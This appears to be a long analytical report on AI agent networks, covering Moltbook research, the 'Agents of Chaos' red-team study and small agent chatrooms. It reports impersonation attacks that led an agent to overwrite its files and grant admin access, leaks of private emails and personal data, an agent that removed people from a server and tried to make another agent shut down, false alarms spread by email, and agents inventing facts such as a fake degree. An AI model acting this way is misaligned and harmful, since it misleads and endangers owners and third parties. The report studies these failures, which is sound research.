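Li also searched for the first appearance of each of six themes, checked the timing of the author who introduced it, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown.

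| Theme | First author's timing | Fall in share of posts after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Hostility to humans | In between (CoV 0.88) | 7.2-fold | Probably started by a person |
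| "My human" | Could not be classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | Could not be classified | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

No theme began with a clearly autonomous account, and Li concludes that the posts behind the headlines were probably human performances. The case for human origin is good for "my human", because Moltbook's own skill file suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. For the other themes, it depends on the timing test and on a rule that a theme is probably human-seeded if its share more than halved after the restart. The share of "my human" also more than halved, but Li attributes this to a disruption of the site's suggestions. A theme's share could also have fallen because many new agents arrived and posted about something else, since more than 37,000 agents posted for the first time after Li's initial observation period.

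The keyword searches were crude as well. Li's list of keywords for hostility included "humans are", which could also begin a compliment. The first "consciousness" post was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considered it too sophisticated for a model to have written unprompted, but current language models write about such subjects easily.

According to Astral Codex Ten, a person called rk gave a different account of Crustafarianism, claiming that their agent had started the religion's community "while I slept". Nobody seems to have checked this against the agent's transcripts, which would be much better evidence than the timing of its posts. The claim could also be consistent with Li's measurements, if the agent posted irregularly without anyone telling it to.

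The agents' standing instructions could explain much of the talk about consciousness, even if no person was secretly writing the posts and the agents weren't conscious. Dube and colleagues point out that OpenClaw's identity file describes the agent as waking up fresh each session, with its files as its memory, and as becoming someone. It also encourages the agent to have opinions. A model trained on human writing about death and forgetting can easily turn those lines into anxious reflections. One agent wrote that its memory "dies every session unless I beg the filesystem to remember", which is melodramatic but describes the software accurately. In that case, people had written the instructions that led to the topic, even though nobody chose it on the day.

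### Whether the agents influenced one another

The second team, Li and colleagues, tested whether Moltbook changed its members, as a community does. They converted 290,251 posts, dating from the site's launch to 8 February, into numbers so that a computer could compare their meanings.

One test checked whether votes influenced what agents posted next. The team picked out the three best-rated and three worst-rated posts from each run of ten by an agent, then checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the popular ones. On average they did not, and the results looked the same when the team shuffled the votes at random. In another test, the team compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on a post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the later posts were no more similar to the post it commented on than the earlier ones were, and the results looked much the same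 when the team substituted a random post from the same day.

The team also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential accounts or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, five of those drew references to particular accounts or posts, and only one drew valid references. After more than a week of constant activity, the agents had no shared idea of which accounts or posts mattered on the site.

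The vote test had limited data, because more than half the posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' larger collection had no upvotes. Its result is still plausible, since agents kept little of what they read in the feed, according to Dube and colleagues. Dube and colleagues also stress that a post takes up only a small share of the context window, but this matters less, because a single sentence can determine a model's entire reply if it contains the request.

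### Theater, slop and the remaining danger

Critics dismissed Moltbook as theater, with people performing through their agents, or as slop, meaning worthless machine-written text. The research supports much of this view. Scripts and token commands produced much of the volume, discussions did not develop, and researchers found no sign that agents learned from each other. On this evidence, claims in January that a machine society had formed were wrong.

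But shallow talk can still contain instructions and secrets. A planted instruction can work if one agent reads it once, even if no agent replies to it, upvotes it or remembers it later. The tests of influence measured changes in what agents wrote over their next ten or twenty posts, so they would have missed an agent that opened a link or sent off a file and then went back to its usual subjects. Zenity's harmless test on the site showed that agents did open links. Zerhoudi and colleagues found apparent credentials in the same text that they judged to be socially empty, and a thief can use a leaked key even if nobody has replied to the post containing it.

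The danger would remain even if people wrote the most dramatic posts, because strangers would then have a way to put text in front of thousands of assistants with access to their owners' accounts. The other agents did not help filter it. The ten accounts with the most harmful output received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

The emptiness probably limited the spread of instructions from agent to agent. An instruction spreads only if the agents that read it repeat it, and agents that forget the feed and rarely answer each other are unlikely to do so. That protection came from the design of the software and the site's routine at the time, and would weaken if agents remembered more or returned more often to the same threads.

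### The site by autumn 2026

Posts about consciousness and religion had largely disappeared by October. *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian business magazine Exame, compared posts from the viral phase with posts from June to September, in a sample of 24,538. The share containing words about consciousness and existence fell from 5.4% to 1.1%, and the share mentioning Crustafarianism fell from 16.7% to 0.7%. The early figure for Crustafarianism is more than 30 times Li's, so the two analyses must have used very different samples or search terms. The direction of the change is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

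Practical subjects had become more common. Agent engineering rose from 15.7% to 27.6% of posts, and security and permissions doubled from 6.8% to 13.8%. Posting had also become far more concentrated. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the recent posts in the sample, compared with 6% for the ten busiest in the viral phase, and 80% of recent posts were in the "general" community, although the site listed more than 33,000 communities.

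Exame cautions that this shows heavy automation but not that agents decide for themselves what to publish. The most upvoted titles in September were about tool calls that stay queued after losing authorization, systems that report success before a task is done, and approvals that should have an expiry date.

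## Moltbook: what the site's operator could control

An owner could switch off one assistant, but Moltbook's operator could change the routine of every agent that followed its instruction files, without first contacting their owners. The operator could also program its server to refuse a post or comment.

### Six changes to the rules

Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes in those files, which give some idea of how strong this control was. They used 41 copies of the files saved by the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, from 30 January to 5 March 2026. Twenty-seven were of the skill file, 12 of the heartbeat routine, and two of rules.md, a list of limits on agents that Moltbook added during those weeks. The researchers compared each copy with the next and treated every change as a natural experiment, meaning a comparison based on a change that somebody else made for their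 own reasons. They usually compared the seven days before the change with the seven days after it.

| Date | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Check-ins every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts that received any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Caps on an agent's first 24 hours | New agents' first-day actions fell by 88% |
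| 14 February | Ban on crypto promotion in the "general" community | Crypto posts there fell by 83% |
| 25 February | Puzzle before a post appears, and looser advice on following other agents | Posts rose by 160%, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | Redesigned heartbeat routine | Posts fell by 48% |

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of a change from the effects of everything else that happened in the same fortnight. Moltbook also published each new file to all agents at once, so the researchers had no group on the old rules to compare with. Activity on the site was also very unstable. Comments peaked at 2.2 million in a single day between 4 and 6 February. On 11 and 12 February, posts surged to 148,897 a day while comments dropped below 10,000. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute these swings to the instruction changes too, but the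 surges fall inside the comparison periods for several of the changes, which makes it hard to tell one change's effect from another's.

### The caps and the crypto ban

The caps of 8 February limited a new agent to three posts, 20 comments and one new community in its first 24 hours. The mean number of first-day actions per agent fell from 32.91 to 3.96. Posts hardly changed, going from 3.78 to 3.57 per agent, so almost all of the drop was in comments and other activity, which fell from about 29 actions per agent to 0.4.

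A limit of 20 comments could cause such a steep fall if a few accounts had been writing most of the comments. If 99 of 100 new agents write nothing and the other, a script, writes 2,900 comments, the mean is 29 comments per agent. Stopping the script at 20 comments lowers the mean to 0.2. Scripts like this were active on Moltbook, so the caps may well have worked by stopping a handful of accounts. That result would be useful, but it differs from the researchers' conclusion that the rule changed how every new agent behaved.

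The size of the effect is uncertain. Comments peaked in the week before the caps and then collapsed among older agents as well as new ones. Nearly three times as many new agents arrived in the second period (68,629, against 24,478 in the first), and many of them may have been bulk posters that never commented. The mean of 3.57 posts is also above the limit of three, so either Moltbook did not enforce that limit on every account or the researchers' "first day" did not match Moltbook's 24 hours.

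The evidence that the crypto ban worked is weaker. Crypto posts in "general" fell from 24,055 a day to 4,167, but their share of the community's posts only fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. If those percentages cover the same posts, other posts there fell 79%, from about 35,300 a day to about 7,500. That is almost as large as the fall in crypto posts, and a ban on crypto promotion can't explain it. More likely, the week before the ban included the surge of 11 and 12 February, and posting of every kind then subsided.

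The ban may have had a slower effect, since the crypto share had fallen to 15.1% in the week before 25 February. It then rose to 53.1%, higher than before the ban. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that crypto promoters either got past the new puzzle or exploited the looser advice on following.

### The puzzle and the new routine

Moltbook's puzzle is a reverse captcha, a test intended to let machines in and keep people out. It is a lobster-themed maths problem written in garbled text, which a language model can read much faster than a person can. A person can still get in by having a script send the problem to a model. Passing the test also doesn't show who chose the words of the post, as Exame points out.

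The skill file began describing the puzzle on 25 February. The same version dropped advice to be very selective about following other agents. In the week that followed, posts rose from 12,176 a day to 31,629. The share flagged as spam nearly doubled, taking spam posts from about 1,000 a day to about 4,900. Because the two changes arrived together, the data can't show which of them, if either, contributed to the rise.

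Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the puzzle failed to reduce spam, but it may still have limited how much of it other agents saw. Before the change, 60.3% of posts had passed verification, compared with 27.6% afterwards. Given the daily totals, verified posts rose from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day, while posts still waiting for verification rose from roughly 3,500 to 21,100. Nearly all of the extra posts were therefore stuck at the puzzle. If Moltbook kept waiting posts out of other agents' feeds, the puzzle held back most of the increase. However, the researchers collected these posts through the site's public interface, so Moltbook had not hidden them completely.

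The redesigned routine had four steps instead of eight. Agents were to make replying to activity on their own posts their first priority, upvote what they enjoyed, and not post "just because it's been a while". Daily posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616. The researchers attribute the fall directly to the last instruction, but the starting figure comes from the surge that followed 25 February, and that surge might have been fading anyway. Even after the fall, the site had 45% more posts a day than before the surge.

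The date of the redesign is also uncertain. The archive first captured the new routine on 5 March, but the researchers estimate that it appeared around 1 March. They split the data at 5 March, so some of the "before" days may belong to the new routine. Only four days of data remained after the split.

### Why limits hold better than advice

Zerhoudi and colleagues' main conclusion is that hard constraints changed agents' behaviour but soft guidance did not. Several of the measurements are poor, but the way hard constraints work makes the conclusion plausible. The server can check an account's age and how many posts it has made that day, and reject any post over the limit, regardless of what the model decided or whether a model was involved.

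Advice in the skill file can affect an agent only if the current text is in its context window, where thousands of words of other instructions can outweigh it, and the model treats the advice as relevant. An agent that saved the file in January would not have a sentence added in February unless it downloaded the file again. A script that publishes token commands doesn't read the file, so a written ban on crypto promotion has no effect on it.

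The study's two categories don't quite fit its own cases. The researchers count the redesigned routine as a hard constraint, but the line they credit for the fall in posts is written advice that an agent could ignore. The crypto "filter" was also a sentence in a file. A better division would separate limits that the server enforces, steps in the routine that the agent fetches at every check, and general advice in a file that the agent may have read only once.

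The evidence that agents follow the routine's steps is mixed. The skill file had long recommended upvoting, but the routine did not include it until the redesign. The share of comments with an upvote then rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. Replying to activity on one's own posts became the top priority, but authors took part in 12.7% of threads, compared with 13.1% before. Four days may have been too few for the change to show. The shorter interval between checks is more convincing evidence that a written instruction had an effect, because it determines when an agent next acts and leaves the model little to interpret.

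Moltbook's operator also influenced agents through its choice of examples. In all 41 copies of the files, every example of how to publish a post used the "general" community. That community received 63.4% of all posts, although agents had 5,400 communities to choose from. Token commands account for much of that share, but "general" still has about 38% of posts when they are excluded. Because no copy used a different example, the researchers could not test how much of this concentration came from the wording.

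The operator made less use of its power to moderate. Moltbook flagged 10% of the collected posts and 1.1% of the comments as spam. It otherwise relied on agents to vote down bad material, but only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments had received a downvote. Zerhoudi and colleagues recommend three measures that only the operator could have introduced: limits on the most prolific accounts, stronger account verification, and automatic classifiers that pass suspect posts to human reviewers.

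### Meta buys the site and changes the terms

The study's data end on 9 March, the day before Meta bought Moltbook for an undisclosed price. Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research unit. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said the deal would open "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses".

In The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, a Meta spokesperson singles out the founders' approach of connecting agents through an "always-on directory". Since Moltbook requires an owner to claim each agent, such a directory would be a registry of agents tied to their owners. An assistant could look up another person's assistant, contact it and know whom it was acting for. If something went wrong, an investigator could trace an agent's account to a person, though the registry would not show what the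 agent had been instructed to do.

Within a week of the purchase, the site also had new terms of service. The original terms were five short rules that made agents responsible for the content they posted and owners responsible for monitoring their agents. But Moltbook told agents in its skill file that their humans were responsible for their behaviour. An agent cannot pay compensation or appear in court, so the original terms left unclear who, if anyone, would answer for a harmful post.

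The replacement is a long legal document, which Business Insider reported on 16 March, according to Digital Today. Financial Express' *How Meta’s new terms of service for Moltbook* quotes the document's most prominent clause, in bold capitals, which gives agents no legal standing to use the service and makes users "solely responsible" for whatever their agents do or fail to do. This applies "whether they act autonomously or otherwise", according to AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*. Metro Libre's *Moltbook actualiza sus condiciones para responsabilizar a los usuarios* adds that it applies however much users control or supervise their agents, and whether or not they knew about or intended the action. Moltbook may suspend users who break its policies and incurs no liability for doing so. Users must be at least 13 or have a parent's permission.

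Meta seems to have required every owner to accept these terms. *Meta Acquires Moltbook* (2026), a blog post, reproduces a message on X by a user called Prakash, who wrote that the company had cancelled all API keys. To get a new one, an agent's owner had to agree to the terms and pass human verification. This is one user's account, not a statement from Meta. If it is right, the operator shut out every agent at once and required a person to act before any could return, which is the strongest use of its control in Moltbook's history. Owners would also have had to decide again whether their assistants should be there, though they were agreeing to legal terms and not to what the assistants would say.

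### The site under Meta

Moltbook was still running in October 2026 and still used the puzzle and the procedure for claiming an agent. Its instructions recommended that agents visit every 30 minutes to check notifications, reply to comments, read the feed and vote. Schlicht's team had introduced that interval on 5 February, and it stayed in place after the site changed owners.

Growth had almost stopped by 1 October, when Exame found 2.92 million registered agents, about 24,000 more than on 6 June. After eight months, only about 214,000 of them, or 7.3%, were verified and linked to a human, some 7,000 more than in June. These verified accounts are the useful ones for a company interested in a directory of agents and the people behind them.

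Even a verified account may not lead to an identifiable person. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents in the first 40 days. Of these, 71.1% had neither a profile picture nor a description, and half had no followers. Only eight had claimed more than one agent, and the researchers conclude that there were no bot farms. But Moltbook allowed one agent per X account, so somebody who wanted a hundred agents would have needed a hundred X accounts, which would probably look just as bare. Email confirmation doesn't help much if the same person can open a hundred mailboxes.

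### Who could act and who would answer

The new terms make owners responsible for their agents, although owners see less of the site than Meta does. The change of 5 February, for example, allowed an agent up to 42 extra visits a day without requiring its owner's approval. If Meta made a similar change now, each owner would be solely responsible under the terms for anything their agent posted on the extra visits, even if the owner didn't know the schedule had changed.

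Owners also had little chance of noticing, because routine checks were silent by default. In *Surprise! The One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You*, MacCleery (2026) counts this silence as part of a wider problem she calls "data betrayal", the gap between what people believe they have consented to and what happens to their data.

The operator knew which instructions were in force, could see how agents across the site responded, and could reverse a change within hours. It could not see the private files and settings behind an agent's posts, and only the owner decided which passwords the agent would hold and what else it had been told to do. That is the best argument for the terms, since an operator that accepted liability for millions of programs it couldn't inspect would be taking a large risk. But the argument applies only to what the owner set up, not to instructions that the operator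 wrote and delivered to every agent.

The terms also hold owners equally responsible whether they read every transcript or have never opened one. But the terms are an agreement between Meta and its users, and someone whose password an agent leaked, or whose own assistant followed a planted instruction, may never have agreed to them. Even if Meta can assign responsibility to owners by contract, that does not settle whether they should bear it.

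Meta now plans a much larger network that would give it far more information. Its Muse service, launched in September 2026, gives people personal agents, and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada have created one. According to Finance.ua's *Meta хочет объединить миллиарды ИИ-агентов Muse в одну сеть*, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that he wants billions of users and wants their agents to work with one another. Meta supplies the Muse agents and would also run the network between them, so it could in principle examine both their conversations and the instructions the agents were given.

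Early complaints about Muse suggest why that would matter. One user said that agents had analysed private messages without permission, and another reported that an agent had given their home address to a stranger. Meta also had to fix a flaw that could have let attackers take over accounts. The company has not yet explained how the agents will work together or what data they will exchange.

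## Agents of Chaos: a test of assistants sharing a chat server

In early 2026, a team based mostly at Northeastern University set up six OpenClaw assistants, put them in group chats and invited people to test them. Unlike the researchers who studied Moltbook, the team could read the private instructions and files behind the agents' posts as well as the posts themselves. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes sixteen cases from the test. The project's website, also called *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026), lists ten of them as failures and six as cases in which the agents behaved well.

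The team began setting up the agents on 28 January, opened them to testers on 2 February and ended the test on 17 February. Twenty AI researchers took part. Some made ordinary requests, while others tried to make the agents misbehave. The project began as a "fun weekend experiment", according to Northeastern University's *They wanted to put autonomous AI to the test*.

### The agents and their permissions

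The agents used two servers on the chat service Discord, one run by a researcher called Chris and the other by a researcher called Andy.

| Agents | Model | Owner | Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, Flux | Kimi K2.5 | Chris | Chris's |
| Jarvis | Kimi K2.5 | "Danny", an invented person | Chris's |
| Quinn | Kimi K2.5 | Avery | Chris's |
| Doug, Mira | Claude Opus 4.6 | Andy | Andy's |

Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer on a rented server) with 20 gigabytes of storage. The agents had email accounts and could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights. The team placed no limits on their tools and let them rewrite their own instructions.

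The separate machines kept the agents away from their owners' personal files, which is safer than many home installations. The set-up was otherwise looser than OpenClaw's maintainers advise, since they designed the program for one trusted owner. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues acknowledge this in the later web version of *Agents of Chaos*, which links the text to the chat logs, and call the result a "homebrewed" system for many agents and users. The failures are therefore weak evidence about an assistant that only its owner can message, but more relevant to one that its owner has added to a group chat.

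### Whose words an agent obeyed

The study defines an owner as the person who configured the agent, controlled its machine and could change its permissions. Everyone else was a non-owner, including colleagues the owner had never mentioned to the agent.

Messages from the owner and from strangers both reach the model as text in its context window. The agent's files named the owner, but the model couldn't prove that a particular message came from that person. It had to judge from clues such as the sender's name, account number and tone, and from any earlier conversation it could see. Shapira and colleagues found that the agents tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most recently, urgently or forcefully.

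The agents often did what non-owners asked, even when the non-owners didn't pretend to be anyone else. Doug and Mira ran commands and moved files for a researcher who had no authority over them. Ash gave another researcher a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. The agents did turn down requests that looked openly suspicious, but in one case Doug revealed Andy's private email address while refusing to arrange a meeting with him.

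Jarvis managed a mailbox in which the team had planted personal details about its invented owner. A researcher who was not the owner asked directly for the Social Security number in one of the emails, and Jarvis refused. When the researcher asked for the emails themselves, Jarvis handed them over with that number, a bank account number and medical details still in them.

According to the project website, the agents had "a mandate to be helpful to any researcher who asked". This weakens the finding that they obeyed non-owners, because helping the lab's researchers was part of their job. The mandate doesn't explain the leaks as easily, since a human assistant with the same mandate would not normally give one colleague everybody else's email.

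Impersonation caused the most complete loss of control. A researcher first took Chris's name in a channel where Ash had already treated the researcher as suspicious. Ash detected that the account was not Chris's and refused. In a new private channel, without access to the earlier exchange, Ash accepted the impostor as its owner. It then overwrote its memory and character files, changed its own name and gave the impostor administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent Discord account number into the agent's instructions, but this would not help with messages that arrive through other services.

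Even an agent that correctly identifies whom to obey can reply in the wrong place. Ash told one researcher it would reply only by email, then posted in a public Discord channel that she had given it a secret to keep. The agents did not reliably track who could read each channel. OpenClaw leaves an agent's long-term memory file out of group chats for privacy, but that default doesn't cover what the agent finds in a mailbox or writes in a channel.

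The model developer could also interrupt a conversation. Quinn's replies about a jailed Hong Kong publisher and about research into censorship by language models stopped partway with "unknown error". Shapira and colleagues attribute this to Moonshot AI, which trains and hosts Kimi K2.5. Neither the owner nor the others in the channel could tell from the error message who had stopped the agent or why, so this explanation is an inference, although the pattern of topics supports it.

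### Conversations with no natural end

The tests of endless conversation began with a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be replying to each other without stopping, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. In fact, a person had been prompting them to continue every few messages. The owner could see the whole exchange and could end it, but misunderstood what was causing it.

The team then tried to produce a real loop. In the first attempt, a non-owner asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, and Ash sensibly stopped after about three minutes. In the second, Ash turned a similar request into two background programs with no instruction to stop, and reported that the setup was complete.

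The third attempt was a conversation between Ash and Flux about their recent projects. Flux mistook its own earlier messages in the channel for those of a second copy of itself and began publishing its source code so the two could compare. Ash correctly described the mistake but did not intervene. Flux recognized its mistake after about six minutes.

In the last attempt, a non-owner told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages, each time with a follow-up question. The agents then designed a protocol for coordinating with each other and wrote a skill for it, though the non-owner had requested neither. Flux also created a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

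The two versions of the study give different lengths for this exchange. According to the original paper, it continued for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens and ended when the owner intervened. According to the web version, it lasted about one hour on 8 February, until the agents stopped their own scheduled jobs. The shorter figure is better supported, because the web version links to the messages in which the agents stop. The test ended nine days after 8 February, so Shapira and colleagues may have first assumed that the exchange was still running.

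The web version gives no token count, and the original version's figure of 60,000 is hard to interpret. If Ash and Flux each processed as much fixed text per reply as the Moltbook agent that Dube and colleagues examined, about 25,300 tokens, then 60,000 tokens would cover fewer than three replies. The figure probably counts only the messages themselves, in which case the owner would have been billed for many more tokens.

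With the correction, this is a weak example of agents that can't stop talking, because these two did stop. Other cases are clearer. After a researcher complained that Ash had named him in a public post, Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it still answered whenever somebody new addressed it. Ash had no way to mute a channel in OpenClaw. Another agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, kept answering messages it had already answered until the team restricted it to unread ones.

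### What the agents passed on

A non-owner also persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to keep a link to the document in its memory. The non-owner could still edit the document, much as Moltbook's operator could rewrite its heartbeat file. After the non-owner changed the rules, Ash removed people from the server, including members of the research team, and emailed another agent, Flux, to try to make it shut down.

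Ash then shared the document with Jarvis and explained it, although nobody had told it to. Shapira and colleagues describe this as extending the attacker's control to a second agent. They do not report that Jarvis acted on the document or that Flux shut down. The case shows that an agent can pass on a bad set of rules, but not that the agent receiving them will follow them.

Similarly, the study shows a false claim reaching people quickly but does not show another agent believing or repeating it. After the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as Chris told Ash that an invented man was planning violence and asked it to warn everyone. Ash emailed its whole contact list, and within minutes several people in the project were asking about the message. Ash also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook but failed because its account was suspended.

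An agent outside the lab accused Ash of stealing credentials. A researcher had asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret, and Ash wiped its own email set-up, which did not delete the message from the email provider's server. At Chris's request, Ash later posted an account of the previous day on Moltbook. The next day, acquaintances told the team that the outside agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests". The accusation was wrong, since the researcher who owned the secret had approved the wipe.

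The same readiness to share was useful on Andy's server. After being prompted to pass on what it had learned, Doug taught Mira how to download research papers. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked the download. The two then compared their set-ups until they found an address that worked.

Doug also warned Mira about a researcher who had separately asked each of them to move a file. Doug had refused and Mira had complied. When both posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug recognized the request and told Mira that the researcher was probing their systems. Mira agreed to stop carrying out the researcher's file requests and asked Andy whether she or Doug had been right. Nobody had told them to discuss the requests with each other, although Andy had started the activity by reminding both to check their email.

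This is the study's best example of agents overseeing one another. Doug's accusation happened to be accurate, because the researcher was testing them. But Mira changed its behaviour largely because of what Doug said, and an agent that wrongly accused somebody in the same channel might be just as persuasive.

In another test, Doug and Mira both correctly rejected an email from a researcher who posed as Andy and claimed that an impostor had taken over his accounts. They checked the claim by asking the Discord account that had supposedly been taken over. They also treated each other's agreement as further confirmation, although both relied on that account and ran on the same model. A second agent adds little protection if it repeats the first one's reasoning.

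Ash refused to pass on at least one harmful message. A researcher tried to get it to publish a fake system notice telling other agents to send their identifiers to an outside address and spread a false alarm. Ash recognized the purpose and kept refusing when the researcher disguised the instructions in other ways.

### How little the agents did unprompted

People started and directed most of the agents' actions. OpenClaw's heartbeats and scheduled jobs allowed an agent to write its own list of steps and work through it, but the agents rarely used them this way. They usually asked for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously, as Ash was.

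Faulty software explains some of this. Scheduled jobs often failed until an upgrade during the test that the paper dates to 10 February. Before the upgrade, most actions that looked autonomous still involved a person who had noticed a failure, restarted a job or told the agent to check its email. But the team found that even after the upgrade, agents seldom created scheduled jobs without the owner's direction.

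A page on the Agents of Chaos website, *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), gives a different impression. It counts 707 edits that Ash, Doug and Mira made to text files in 335 sessions over 22 days. It claims that no researcher prompted some of their longest writing, including Ash's 13,000-word analysis of Moltbook and Doug's proposal for a communication protocol between agents. The two accounts could both be true if the agents had broad instructions and chose the subjects themselves. The number of sessions doesn't show how much the agents did unprompted, because a person's message can also start a session.

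The contrast with Moltbook probably comes more from the agents' instructions than from their models. Moltbook's skill gave every agent a routine for returning to the site and taking part, while the lab's agents would mostly have had to write such a routine themselves. If instructions explain the contrast, idle conversation between assistants depends heavily on whether someone has set up a routine for it, and an owner may be able to stop most of it by removing that routine.

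A person who starts an action does not necessarily supervise what follows. On 1 February, the day before testing began, Ash made 2,489 tool calls in three sessions, far more than anyone was likely to check one by one.

### How far the findings reach

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that certain failures were possible, which requires only a single example. They did not estimate how often the failures occur. They also did not record every unsuccessful attempt, and several researchers had tried to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from the cases they chose to publish.

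The testers were colleagues and collaborators encouraged to break the agents, so they probably found more faults than ordinary users would have in two weeks. But they did not want to steal money or cause lasting damage, and a determined criminal might have gone further.

Comparisons between the two models are also unreliable because all the Kimi agents were on one server and both Claude agents were on the other, with different owners and tests. Ash appears in eight of the sixteen cases by the website's count, so its long record of failures partly reflects how much attention it received.

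No direct repeat of the test with newer models seems to have been published. The closest later work, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents offline and paired each with a control that removed only the suspected cause. In one incident, a coding agent had deleted a company's live database because its tests used the same database. Current models repeated the deletion in about half of the runs, but in none of the 15 control runs, where the tests used a temporary database.

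Across all the incidents, agents built on five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls. Every scenario came from a case that had already gone wrong, so these rates don't measure how often agents fail in everyday use. The rates also combine many kinds of work, so they don't show how often a newer assistant would obey the wrong person in a group chat.

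They do show that newer models still make serious mistakes under controlled conditions, which *Agents of Chaos* could not establish. Wang and colleagues also found that 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm had no attacker, and that the agent was doing what its task required but missed an ordinary hazard. A test like the one at Northeastern, where many participants were trying to trick the agents, could easily miss such mistakes.

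## Small private rooms: a dinner party, a start-up and a shop

The testers at Northeastern were trying to make agents misbehave. In three smaller rooms, odd conversations began without anyone trying to trick the agents, and the organiser could read every message.

The organisers differed in how much they controlled beyond the chatroom itself. Dorothy Chang, a venture capital investor, opened a chatroom to other people's assistants, so she could see only their posts. The journalist Evan Ratliff set up a company staffed by agents, all of which he owned. Anthropic, with its partner Andon Labs, put agents in charge of an office shop. It had also trained the model they ran on, so it was owner, site operator and model developer at once. Its agents still spent whole nights talking about things unrelated to the shop, and staff found out in the morning.

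### Fourteen assistants at dinner

Twenty-two technology founders and investors had dinner at a New York restaurant in September 2026 while 14 of their AI assistants met in an online chatroom. The New York Times saw a transcript, and The Indian Express carried the Times's report. Chang worried that the assistants might write something inappropriate, band together to do harm, or post so much that they crashed the site. She limited the chat to 30 minutes, banned links, and let the assistants share only information their owners had approved.

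Chang's agent, Margot, opened with a routine from human networking events, in which everyone introduces themselves, asks for help with something and offers help in return. Some agents offered to compare notes on what makes an agent's output useful. Others misunderstood and asked the group a question instead of asking for help. Rhea, an agent belonging to Nitish Garg, founder of the AI company CellCog, invited the others onto a podcast it hosts about working with people.

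Later, one agent complained that agents still depend on email, "a protocol from 1982". Another challenged the others to name a decision the agents could make together without their owners. If none of them could, it wrote, they were discussing "protocol theater". The New York Times doesn't report an answer.

Chang read parts of the chat aloud at the table, and the guests mostly agreed with the positions their agents had taken. Edmund Cuthbert, another founder, enjoyed watching his agent argue but concluded that the agents "didn't achieve anything". Infobae, summarizing the report, also noted that the conversation led to no operational decisions. This shouldn't count as a failure, since nobody had asked for any. But the opening routine did give the agents a small task, and the report doesn't mention any agent later doing a favour for another.

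Chang could check some of her rules more easily than others. She could close the room on time, and ordinary software can reject a message that contains a web address. The ban on links also removed the route that Zenity's researchers had used to draw agents off Moltbook. But only the owners knew what information they had cleared their agents to share. If an agent had revealed its owner's fundraising plans, Chang would have seen the message without knowing whether the owner had agreed to it.

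The time limit also applied only to the room. Rhea offered to follow up with interested agents afterwards, which would have moved the conversation somewhere Chang could not read it. When Garg later asked whether Rhea had enjoyed socializing, it called the chat "the best 30 minutes of my job so far". A model trained to please will usually answer a friendly question that way, so the reply is poor evidence that Rhea enjoyed it. Still, the chat inspired Garg to build an app where CellCog's agents could socialize with others.

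### The staff outing

Ratliff began building his company, HurumoAI, in June 2025 for his podcast, *Shell Game*. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, he describes two agent co-founders and three other agent employees, who could send email, chat on Slack and make phone and video calls. They built a working app, but about 10% of what they told him was made up.

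The agents acted only when something triggered them, such as a calendar alert, an email or a Slack message. In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), Ratliff explains that this caused trouble in groups, because every agent's message could trigger the others. One agent would claim to have gone hiking at the weekend, a second would praise the trail, and a third would reply to that. He found that, without clear instructions on when to stop, they could continue for hours.

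In the costliest example on record, Ratliff joked about a company offsite, and the agents exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates in two hours, according to R&D World. This used $30 of prepaid credits for running the models, or about 20 cents a message. At the same rate, an eight-hour night would produce about 600 messages and cost about $120.

R&D World reports that Ratliff shut the agents down. In his interview with Clearer Thinking, he says more generally that such conversations run until the platform has no credits left. Both could be true if he stepped in on this occasion and the credits ran out on others.

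The outing is also a hard case for the test of whether an owner could name the task behind a message, because Ratliff could easily have named this task but had never set it. The agents had treated a passing remark as an assignment, and each reply gave the others more to plan.

Idle talk at HurumoAI could also affect later work, because each agent kept a running record of everything it had said and done in a Google document and consulted it in later conversations. Kyle Law, the agent acting as chief executive, invented a Stanford degree and kept repeating the claim because it was now in his record, which grew to about 300 pages. An agent that invented a hiking trip could likewise keep treating it as fact.

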